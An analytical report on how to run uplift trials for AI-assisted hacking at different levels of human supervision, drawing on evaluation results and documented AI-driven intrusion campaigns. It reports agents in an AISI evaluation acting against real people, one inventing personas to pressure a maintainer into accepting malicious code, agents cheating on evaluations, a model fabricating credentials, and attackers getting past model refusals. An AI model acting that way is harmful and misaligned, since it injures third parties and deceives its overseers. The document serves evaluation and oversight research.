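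Mythos Preview at first failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range about industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, AISI reported in May that Mythos had completed Cooling Tower and had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two sets of ten runs would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time even if the true success rate had not changed.

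Zero Energy was a much harder test. AISI spent five months building this imitation of a research company's network, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It did not build in a route to the goal, so an agent had to find a weakness that the designers did not know about. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

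Two OpenAI models did, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI describes both Astra models as succeeding "without human help", so their runs fit the definition of this condition better than RAND's runs do.

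However, AISI obtained these results with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated defences, but no person or AI responded to the attack. It was also small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. A misconfiguration gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had planned, with access to internal systems but no login credentials (AISI, quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version.

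The lack of responders may have mattered a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion challenges, compared with 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra had therefore improved most at breaking in, which Zero Energy tests thoroughly, and hardly at all at evasion, which matters more when defenders are watching. Results from short tests can also be misleading, since GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect on the individual network challenges but failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

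AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes, and it suggested that a person steering the agent might improve the results. The agent's success rate therefore doesn't measure uplift or set an upper limit on what an attacker with the model could achieve. Calculating uplift again requires a value of *q* from another source. Very few people can use these models with the safeguards switched off. But Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models of comparable ability, which anyone can download and run, to become available in 2027. The Decoder points out that monitoring, filters and limits on users depend on controlling access, so they cannot reliably carry over to such models. Uplift could then rise sharply even if the agent's success rate did not improve.

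### When the model does better alone

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often do better alone than novices do with their help. The study compared novices with and without access to language models on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience each typically did one coding task. Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but on most of the task sets where a comparison was possible, the best model alone scored higher than novices with access.

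| Task set | Novices using models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model), 11% (average) |

Part of the gap comes from comparing participants with the best model. They could choose among several models and had no way of knowing which would do best. On the pathogen test, where the table gives the average model's score, participants matched that score.

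Another part comes from how people treated the answers. About 83% of the participants with access tried to verify what the models produced, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Checking is sensible when the checker knows the subject, but a novice may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues call this under-reliance, and found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This correlation doesn't prove that telling people to defer would have helped them.

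The result for Humanity's Last Exam was the opposite, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is more useful on open-ended questions. Some of the human advantage may also have come from a few participants discovering that questions from this exam were online in full. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

On the written tests, these models answered from a single prompt rather than working as agents, while the people could spend hours, so the comparison did not favour the models in that respect. Hacking with a chatbot gives people more chances to lose the benefit of the model's help, because they have to carry out its advice as well as recognise that it is good. But hacking also gives quicker feedback than a biology test. A novice who can't judge a suggestion can try it and see whether the server responds, so doubting a good answer may delay her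 by only a few minutes. The biology results can't show which of these effects is larger.

Unsupervised runs show why a small uplift from chat-only advice should not reassure anyone about the model. The same novice might do better by starting an agent and leaving it alone. If people learn to interfere less, uplift can grow even if the model doesn't change.

### How many attempts to count

Someone who can launch an agent once can usually launch it again. If a run succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones in April, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is

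1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Comparing the success rate of runs with that of participants can therefore mislead researchers. The 30% rate for single runs understates what a person with time for five attempts would achieve, and the 83% rate overstates what participants would achieve if they had time for only one.

The number of attempts has to match what a participant would get. In an eight-hour session like RAND's, an agent that needs an hour could make eight attempts one after another, and more if the participant may run several at once. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would not have finished in eight hours. Cost also limits the number of attempts, since five of those runs at the median cost would come to $840.

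Independence between attempts is a strong assumption when the 30% is an average over different challenges, because an agent that fails a challenge beyond its ability will fail it again.

| Where an average of 30% comes from | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Every challenge has a 30% chance per run | 83% |
| Half have a 60% chance, half are impossible | 49% |
| 30% always succeed, 70% are impossible | 30% |

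Giving the agent five attempts at every challenge and counting the challenges it solves at least once avoids the assumption. The first row is the natural model for a single range such as The Last Ones, but three successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

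Attempts can also affect each other, as when one model in RAND's retest built on another's progress. A failed attack on a company may alert its staff and make the next attempt harder, but a failed run on a range without defenders costs only money. Five attempts on such a range may therefore be more likely to produce a success than five attempts on a real company.

### Watching without helping

Agents that run without an operator still need monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained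 it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The incident lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation and learned of the problem only when its general security systems detected unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Some of the agents had received a faulty brief, which led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but others behaved the same way with correct instructions. At least one agent also left accounts and files for others. Later agents found and used them, which damaged the measurements as well.

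"Unsupervised" should mean that nobody helps the agent, though someone may watch it. A monitor may read everything the agent does and stop the run, but may not answer its questions, suggest a next step or start it again, because those are an operator's powers. The Zero Energy runs kept these roles separate. AISI switched off the internet and separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours, and monitoring runs that long requires either staff working in shifts or software that alerts them.

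Blocking a single action is harder to classify. Since the incident, AISI has been introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. A filter that blocks the same connections in every run is part of the environment. But when a person blocks one action and lets the run continue, the block reveals to the agent that this route is closed and may lead it to a better one. An operator who refuses an action under per-action approval does the same thing, so researchers should either end the run or record an intervention.

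Researchers also need a rule for scoring stopped runs. If 12 of 20 runs succeed, 3 fail and the monitor stops 5, the success rate is 80% excluding the stopped runs and 60% counting them as failures. Excluding them is reasonable only when the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the agent's progress. AISI could fairly exclude the one GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy that an infrastructure problem cut short. But AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards forbidden methods. If so, safety stops will mostly end runs that were already going badly, and excluding those runs will make the agent look better than it is.

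Successful runs also need checking, because an agent that reaches the flag by cheating has not shown that it can carry out the attack. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

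## Defining each condition so that others can repeat it

A team trying to repeat a trial knowing only the name "per-action approval" would have to guess whether the agent could put fifty commands into one script, whether the operator could edit its proposals, and what the software did when the operator ignored an approval request. Any wrong guess could change the result. Researchers can prevent this by filling in a specification sheet before the trial starts and publishing it with the results.

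### The specification sheet

The sheet below describes the example trial with one server, one flag and four hours. Its numbers are illustrative. The first part lists the entries that are the same in every arm.

| Entry | Setting in every arm | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | One dated version, the same reasoning setting, no memory of earlier sessions | Software |
| Time budget | Four hours, including any time the agent spends waiting for the operator | Software |
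| Token budget | 50 million tokens per participant, across all attempts | Software |
| Wrong answers | Five, after which the session ends | Software |
| Other help | Manuals and a search engine without AI answers | Software on the workstation, instructions for phones |
| Training | 45 minutes on the arm's own interface, including a practice task | Instructions |
| What staff may say | Staff may repair equipment and read out prepared answers about the rules, but not comment on the target or the AI's work. A safety monitor may only stop the session. | Instructions |

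The second part covers the entries that define the four conditions.

| Entry | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction with takeover | Unsupervised run | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Chat window beside a terminal | Proposed command beside the last output, with approve and reject buttons | Live log, message box and pause button | Box for the brief and a start button, then only a clock | Software |
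| The AI's tools | None (no web search, file uploads or code execution) | Terminal, with commands of up to ten lines | Same terminal and limit | Same terminal and limit | Software |
| What the operator may type | Anything, to the AI or in the terminal | A brief of up to 200 words, then approvals, or rejections with one of four fixed reasons | The same brief, then any message, and any command while the agent is paused | The same brief, then nothing | Software |
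| What needs approval | Nothing, since the AI can't act | Every command; the agent waits for an answer | Nothing | Nothing | Software |
| Takeover | Operator always in control | None | At any time | None | Software |
| Restarts | New chats at any time | Up to two, by the operator | Up to two, by the operator | Up to two, by software, if the agent stops without the flag | Software |
| Standing instructions to the AI | Answer questions | Propose one command at a time | Ask for help after three failures at the same step | Never ask for help | Instructions to the model |
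| How the operator should behave | Use the AI whenever it might help | Read every command before answering | Step in whenever it might help | Leave the agent alone | Instructions |

Several of these entries prevent accidental differences between the arms. Only the approval arm needs the ten-line limit, because a long script would escape review, but applying it to all three agent arms keeps their tools the same. Software restarts the unsupervised agent so that it gets up to three attempts, like the other two agents. The 200-word limit on the operator's brief is a compromise. With 3,000 words, she could do most of the planning before an "unsupervised" run began. If staff wrote the brief instead, she would contribute nothing and the arm would measure only the agent.

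Training has to be the same length in every arm so that its effect isn't confused with the effect of supervision. Training also changes how much people use the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, includes provisional, interview-based advice on uplift studies. Many interviewees had seen participants use the AI less than the researchers expected, and some had seen them use it too much. The standard suggests that researchers consider training both the control and treatment groups in AI tools.

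### What software can enforce

Software can control what an operator is able to do, but not how carefully she does it. For example, it can hold back a command until she clicks "approve", but it can't make her read the command first.

Software can deliver the same standing instructions to the AI in every session, but the model may not follow them. An agent told never to ask for help may still stop and ask a question, so the sheet should state what happens then. In the example trial, the agent would get no answer, and software would restart it if any restarts remained.

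Researchers should also test the software's limits by trying to break them, rather than rely on a product's own label for a setting, such as "Needs approval". Before the first session, a staff member can try to message an unsupervised agent, leave an approval prompt unanswered for an hour and ask the chatbot to run a program.

Phones are harder to control because participants can use them to reach other AI systems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, including some on cybersecurity. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group probably couldn't get the drug. The interviewees suggested using restricted laptops, blocking websites on the network, keeping the groups apart, and letting participants admit to breaking the rules after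 the session without penalty.

### What existing guidance asks for

Under CONSORT, a medical checklist for reports of randomised trials, researchers should describe each intervention "with sufficient details to allow replication", including how and when they actually delivered it. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for AI. Researchers should also state which version of the algorithm they used, what instructions and skills its users needed, how humans interacted with it and what errors it made.

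A companion checklist, SPIRIT, covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added 15 items to it, most of them similar to those in the checklist it accompanies. Researchers running a hacking trial could likewise publish their specification sheet twice, before the trial as planned and afterwards as delivered.

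Checklists help only if researchers fill in the important items. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 medical AI trials published after the new items were introduced and found that the median report covered 90% of those items. But reports consistently left out some items, including the algorithm version, and a second team can't repeat the trial without it.

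*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. It criticises earlier frameworks for giving no guidance on how to document users' instructions, the AI's "degree of autonomy", or how people accepted or changed its outputs. This is a little unfair to the medical checklists, which do ask about human-AI interaction. The criticism is fairer on autonomy, because a general request to describe the interaction may not prompt researchers to say who could approve, take over or restart.

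The 33 guidelines cover keeping chat logs and screen recordings, sharing prompts and monitoring whether participants use the assigned tool, but they don't cover how to define or record the level of autonomy either. The specification sheet's rows on approval, takeover and restarts would therefore be an addition. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

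One guideline recommends giving the treatment and control groups identical interfaces apart from the AI assistance, so that the benefits of a better interface aren't attributed to the AI. This needs adapting when the arms differ in supervision, because the approve button and the live log are then part of the treatment. Researchers can still match the terminal, the layout and the text of the task.

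Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also complained about poor documentation. One of them often couldn't tell from AI developers' reports whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task. Paskov and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to commercial and security restrictions. Security is a good reason to withhold the full logs of a hacking trial, which may contain working attacks, but a specification sheet contains none. Researchers could publish the sheet and give only approved reviewers access to the logs.

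### Checking that the conditions differed

The sheet describes the intended conditions, and the logs record what participants did under them. The table lists five measures of adherence, with illustrative ranges for the example trial.

| Measure | Chat-only advice | Per-action approval | Goal-level direction with takeover | Unsupervised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions run by the human | 100% | 0% | Arm average below 50% | 0% |
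| Share approved without change | Not applicable | Report, no limit | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Median time to approve | Not applicable | At least 4 seconds | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Interventions per hour of agent running time | Not applicable | Report rejections, no limit | Arm average of at least 0.5 | 0 |
| Minutes under human control | Whole session | 0 | Arm average of 5 to 120 | 0 |

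The permissions determine the values of 0%, 100% and zero, so a different result means the software failed. The remaining ranges are matters of judgement.

Researchers have to report how they count each measure. Suppose that, in a trial without the ten-line limit, an operator runs 10 commands herself while the agent runs 90, packed into three scripts. Her share of the actions is 10% if each command counts as one action, but 77% if each script counts as one. The number of interventions per hour also depends on which hours are counted. If the operator corrects the agent twice and it finishes in an hour, the rate is two per hour of running time, but 0.5 per hour of the four-hour session.

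Time to approve is a rough check on whether the operator read the command, though a slow approval doesn't prove that she understood it. At about four words a second, a 20-word command takes five seconds to read. The median is more useful than the mean, because a single long break could raise the mean enough to hide hundreds of instant approvals.

The share of proposals approved without change has no set range because a high value can reflect either good proposals or careless approval. Planted mistakes in the practice task help distinguish the two. In a trial that allows editing, the same measure would also show how often operators rewrote proposals.

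For the chat-only arm, researchers should also report how often and how quickly operators ran suggested commands unchanged, because the table doesn't show whether operators were relaying commands or doing their own planning.

In the takeover arm, ranges apply only to the arm as a whole. Operators tend to leave an agent alone when it is doing well, so a minimum number of interventions per person would classify many of the most successful sessions as violations. But if hardly anyone in the arm intervenes, it differs from an unsupervised arm only in having a pause button. The trial could then show that people rarely intervene, but would provide little evidence of whether intervening helps.

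### Setting the ranges in advance

Researchers should choose these ranges before they see the main results. Otherwise they could pick limits that exclude inconvenient sessions, perhaps without realising it. A pilot with people who won't be in the main trial can show whether the ranges are achievable.

Suppose eight people try the approval arm, and by the last hour three of them have a median approval time below the two-second limit. The researchers would do better to shorten the session, add breaks or make the prompts easier to read, and then run another pilot. If they lowered the limit to one second instead, they would be testing an unsupervised run with short delays. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting all pilot findings and every resulting change.

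Small pilots can miss common problems. If one in five participants would break a certain rule, a pilot with eight people has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of including none of them, compared with about 4% for a pilot with 15. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants, which could cheaply expose broken tasks and loopholes but wouldn't show whether four hours of approval prompts tire people out.

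During the main trial, staff can track the same measures and act on limits set in advance, for example by pausing recruitment if more than 10% of sessions in an arm fall outside that arm's ranges. Whoever decides whether to pause shouldn't know the success rates, because disappointing results could tempt them to do so.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded, after piloting its protocol with volunteers, that uplift studies should aim to describe in rich detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. One reason it gave was that regulators and developers did not yet need a single go/no-go answer. That reason looks weak for hacking, since OpenAI's Critical threshold can require the company to halt development. But the case for description is sound, and adherence measures provide some of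 that description even when a trial is too small to detect uplift.

### When people depart from their condition

Some participants will break the rules or ignore the tool they received. Researchers should record what happened, let the session continue if that is safe, and count the result in the arm the person was assigned to.

Removing rule-breakers from the data, as some of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues suggested for control group members who use AI, can undo the benefit of random assignment. People who break the rules probably differ from those who follow them. In the chat arm, the ones who secretly use an agent may be the most determined to win, and removing them would leave a less determined chat group to compare with a full agent group.

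Analyzing everyone in the arm they were originally assigned to gives the *effect of assignment*, or intention-to-treat effect. This is the difference made by offering one condition instead of the other, and it includes people who ignored the offer. The *effect of use*, or complier average causal effect, is the difference an agent makes among people who use one if assigned to it and not otherwise. The 33 guidelines recommend the effect of assignment as the main result and the effect of use as a check.

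Suppose 50% of the agent group and 35% of the chat group succeed. In the agent group 80% of people actually use an agent, and so do 10% of the chat group. Then

effect of assignment = 50% − 35% = 15 points

effect of use = 15 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 15 / 0.70 ≈ 21 points.

The division works because only some people's behaviour depends on their assignment. The next table shows one way these results could arise with 100 people in each arm. Its totals match the example, but the numbers of successes in each row are invented.

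| Type of person | Number in each arm | Successes in chat arm | Successes in agent arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an agent in either arm | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Uses an agent only in the agent arm | 70 | 25 | 40 |
| Never uses an agent | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 50 |

The first and third types behave the same way in both arms, so their results don't change. All 15 extra successes come from the other 70 people, and 15 out of 70 is about 21%. Researchers can calculate this without knowing who the 70 are. They usually can't know, because someone who uses an agent in the agent arm could belong to either the first or the second type.

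If the researchers removed rule-breakers from the table, the agent arm would keep its 80 agent users, of whom 46 succeed (57.5%), and the chat arm would keep its 90 non-users, of whom 29 succeed (32.2%). The difference would be 25 points. Comparing everyone who used an agent with everyone who didn't, regardless of arm, gives 28 points. Both figures are too high because people who choose to use an agent in either arm are more successful to begin with.

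With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 points for the effect of assignment and from about 2 to 41 for the effect of use. The division makes the estimate larger but no more certain. Poor adherence also makes trials more expensive, because detecting an effect that has shrunk to 70% of its full size takes about twice as many people (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2).

### When the effect of use is wrong

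Estimating the effect of assignment relies mainly on random assignment, complete results and participants who don't affect each other, while estimating the effect of use requires further assumptions.

Assignment must affect success only by changing whether people use an agent. This assumption fails if people in the chat arm get discouraged when they learn that others have agents, or if the agent arm gets better training. It also fails if someone who would use an agent in either arm would use it openly for four hours in the agent arm but secretly for twenty minutes in the chat arm. Her chance of success would then depend on her assignment, even though she counts as a user in either arm.

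There must also be no participants who do the opposite of what their assignment encourages. Such people are probably rare, but someone might refuse to use the trial's agent because she dislikes it, yet use her favourite agent on her phone if she were assigned only a chatbot.

Participants who share tips or attack the same server can affect each other's results, which distorts the measured effects. Running separate sessions and giving each participant a fresh copy of the server largely prevents this.

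Finally, assignment has to change behaviour substantially. If 45% of the agent group and 35% of the chat group used an agent, the researchers would divide the difference in success rates by 0.10, so a chance difference of 3 percentage points would become an estimated effect of 30 points.

The definition of use can distort the estimated effect even when participants follow the rules. One of the 33 guidelines gives the example of counting people as compliant if they used the assigned tool for more than 80% of their tasks. Suppose half of the agent group and 5% of the chat group used an agent that much. The estimated effect of use would rise to 15 / 0.45, or 33 points, although nobody's result had changed. People who used an agent for 60% of their tasks would count as non-users, and the formula would attribute their gains to the heavier users. Counting any use avoids this error, but it groups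 people who tried the agent for five minutes with people who relied on it all day.

This method is also less useful for comparing levels of supervision than for comparing agents with chatbots. A person in the approval arm who clicks "approve" without reading has moved closer to an unsupervised run, but she didn't switch at any clear moment. With four arms, people can also depart from their assigned level in several directions, and a single ratio can't separate them. Researchers can still report the effect of assignment for each pair of arms, alongside adherence measures. When software prevents most departures, the effects of assignment and use are nearly the same, which is a good reason to enforce permissions wherever possible.

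### When the model changes during the trial

The company that provides a model can change it in the middle of a trial without telling the researchers. Paskov and colleagues describe nine challenges and consider only this one specific to language models. One interviewee was planning a cybersecurity study when "the same exact model" began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. The company can also change the safety filters, hidden instructions or agent program around a model without changing the model's name.

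How much a model update harms the comparison depends on when each arm runs. If the chat sessions took place in September, the update in October and the agent sessions in November, the effect of the update could not be separated from the effect of the level of supervision. If every arm ran both before and after the update, the comparison would stay fair, but the result would average over two versions of the model. Suppose 60% of the sessions in each arm came before the update, when an agent raised success by 25 percentage points, and 40% came afterwards, when it raised success by 5. The measured effect would be 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17 points, a gain that neither version produced.

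A model update can also affect some arms more than others. If the updated model refuses more often, an operator using a chatbot can explain that the server belongs to a research exercise, but an unsupervised agent's run may end because nobody is there to explain this.

The best protection against model changes during the trial is a fixed version that the provider guarantees throughout. Where that isn't possible, researchers can spread every arm evenly over the weeks and run the same harmless test requests each morning. Suppose the model normally refuses 5% of them. With 40 independent requests a day, an alarm set at six or more refusals would go off by chance on about 1.4% of days. If the refusal rate rose to 20%, it would go off on about 84% of days. The protocol should state in advance whether an alarm pauses the trial or splits the analysis into periods before and after the alarm.

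Memory can make the AI differ between people even if the model never changes. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) warns that systems that adapt to their users may no longer be equivalent after hundreds of exchanges, even when participants are nominally in the same condition. A fresh account with memory switched off prevents this in a four-hour session. In a trial lasting weeks, switching memory off would also remove a feature that ordinary users have.

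Using a fixed model version keeps the model the same throughout a trial, but the provider may withdraw that version before another team can repeat the trial. The second team could repeat the conditions with a newer model, but a different result wouldn't show that the original result was wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable weights, although such a model may be weaker than the one the trial needs to assess.

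### Strict rules and natural behaviour

Paskov and colleagues describe a general tension between realism and control. The more closely a study resembles ordinary AI use, the more chances participants have to share methods or reach other tools. Incentives create a similar problem, because a large prize for capturing the flag makes participants behave more like motivated attackers but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

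The stricter a trial's supervision rules are, the less naturally operators may behave. For example, the approval arm bans the automatic approval that many experienced users of coding agents turn on. A rule that operators must intervene once every 30 minutes would make the takeover arm easy to describe, but operators would interrupt agents that were doing well and wait too long to help those that weren't.

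Researchers can reduce this conflict by fixing what operators are allowed to do and letting them decide when to do it. A second team can copy a pause button and the rule that operators may press it at any time. It can't make its operators press the button equally often, but it can report the same measures of what they did. If operators took control for a median of 6 minutes in the first trial and 50 in the second, the teams could first check whether that difference explains why their results differ.

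The same approach can make even unrestricted use repeatable. The two teams in the earlier example had a vague "AI access" condition. If they had listed the available modes and logged who used each one and for how long, they would have seen why they measured different uplifts.

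## How real attackers divide the work with AI

Researchers can judge how realistic a trial condition is by comparing it with documented attacks and asking who planned, who executed and when a person stepped in. These cases have no control group, so researchers can't use them to measure uplift, but they show how much of the work some attackers hand over to AI.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

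In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

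Human operators chose the targets. Software the group had built then divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

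These decisions took little time. Anthropic gives durations for two examples, from which the last column of the table is calculated.

| Task | Claude's work | Operator's work | Operator's share of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

For the whole campaign, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't define a unit of work. It could also see only what happened in Claude. Suppose people did 15 hours of visible work for every 85 hours of Claude's, plus 40 hours elsewhere building the attack software and checking results. Claude's share would be 85 of 140 hours, or 61%. Anthropic's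 figure could still be right for tactical work alone, but it would understate how much work the operators had to do.

People in the group had to check Claude's claims because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that turned out not to work. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account, and that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other investigators recognise the same attackers. Anthropic's best evidence is the speed of the attack, which sustained several operations per second at its peak. That speed is good evidence that software executed the attack, but much weaker evidence of who planned it or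 how much people did outside Claude.

The speed also rules out per-action approval. At two operations a second, one hour of Claude's work would need 7,200 approvals, which would take 16 hours at 8 seconds each. The operators were more like the approver described by Feng and colleagues, whom the agent consults only before consequential steps. Of the four trial conditions, goal-level direction with takeover is closest to how the operators worked, but to match it closely, the agent would also have to stop for approval at a few fixed points.

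### A low-skilled attacker's recovered sessions

The most detailed record of an inexperienced attacker comes from a server he had broken into and used to run his agents. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working directory and gave it to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that the files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The sessions showed the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the work.

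Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who often gave vague orders such as "recon this". Claude investigated the target, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, with an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies but contain no evidence that the attacker made any money.

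He therefore chose the goals and left most of the planning and nearly all of the execution to the agent. An order like "recon this" covers only one stage of an attack, so he probably still decided when to start the next. This is goal-level direction with takeover, except that he seems to have lacked the skill to take over.

Neither account gives the number of companies the attacker tried to breach, so we can't calculate a success rate from the fourteen breaches. The attacker could also move on from a well-defended company, whereas a trial participant has to attack the server she is given. OALABS refers to more than 1,000 attacker sessions, but that total may include some sessions by the software developer whose copy of Claude the attacker had stolen, because its folders still held logs of the developer's own projects.

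His lack of skill is also an inference, since an expert might type "recon this" too if it worked. But he asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, which makes OALABS' judgement more convincing.

### Goals and progress checks in ARTEX

In November 2026, the security company Check Point published a study of attackers using ARTEX, an open-source program that directs teams of AI agents. Its developer had released it in July for penetration testing. An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and the agents divide the work among themselves. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how the operator can monitor the agents on a dashboard and intervene. ARTEX's design is therefore close to goal-level direction with takeover.

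Check Point identified 2,557 systems that were hosting ARTEX or had hosted it. The owners of ten had accidentally exposed their full databases, which contained the operators' instructions and the agents' actions. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that many operators set a goal and then did little except check progress and occasionally change priorities. Pedro Drimel Nato, who leads malware analysis at Check Point Research, described the same pattern in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026).

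The table shows three of the campaigns, using details from Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

| What the operator wanted | Duration | What the agents found | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates with passwords | 3 |
| Logins for mobile-game accounts | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
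| Cryptocurrency | 4 days | 230 security findings | No money |

In the certificate campaign, the operator mostly asked how the work was going and which target was closest to being compromised. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens while attacking ten services, or 3.6 billion per service, which is 36 times the limit AISI set for each run on The Last Ones. Check Point estimated that the models cost $700 to $1,500, so even a criminal with little money can afford a much larger token budget than some official tests allow.

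Accounts of the cryptocurrency campaign disagree about the operator's role. IT-Online reports that the agents produced 400,791 messages, more than one a second, without any prompting after the initial goals. According to Spider's Web, the operator first named 292 targets and, when these brought in no money, allowed the agents to look for more victims. That change of goal would be an intervention. The agents sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft, much as Claude overstated its findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

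These ten systems may not represent the rest. Their owners had secured them badly, and more careful operators might also supervise their agents more closely.

### Criminals, activists and state teams

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant, while others left groups of agents to attack several victims for hours or days. In several cases, models refused some requests, but the attackers found ways to continue.

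Two other sources add cases that Anthropic's report does not cover in detail. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) describes a lone attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses prompt logs and other files that hackers left exposed.

| Attacker | Evidence | People's part | AI's part | Nearest condition | What remains unknown |
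|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker in Mexico | Check Point's report, drawing partly on other investigators | Ran two AI tools together | Claude Code generated and ran about three quarters of the commands; GPT-4.1 analysed data and suggested next steps | Goal-level direction with takeover | Who ran the remaining commands, and how suggestions passed between the tools |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Anthropic's monitoring of Claude | Tricked employees, set general goals, demanded payment | Explored systems, wrote and ran scripts, repeated until done | Goal-level direction with takeover | How often people redirected the agents |
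| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Anthropic's monitoring | Chose each target and refined the instructions | Ran commands, stole data and repeated routine jobs on a schedule | Goal-level direction, with some unsupervised jobs | How much people did outside Claude |
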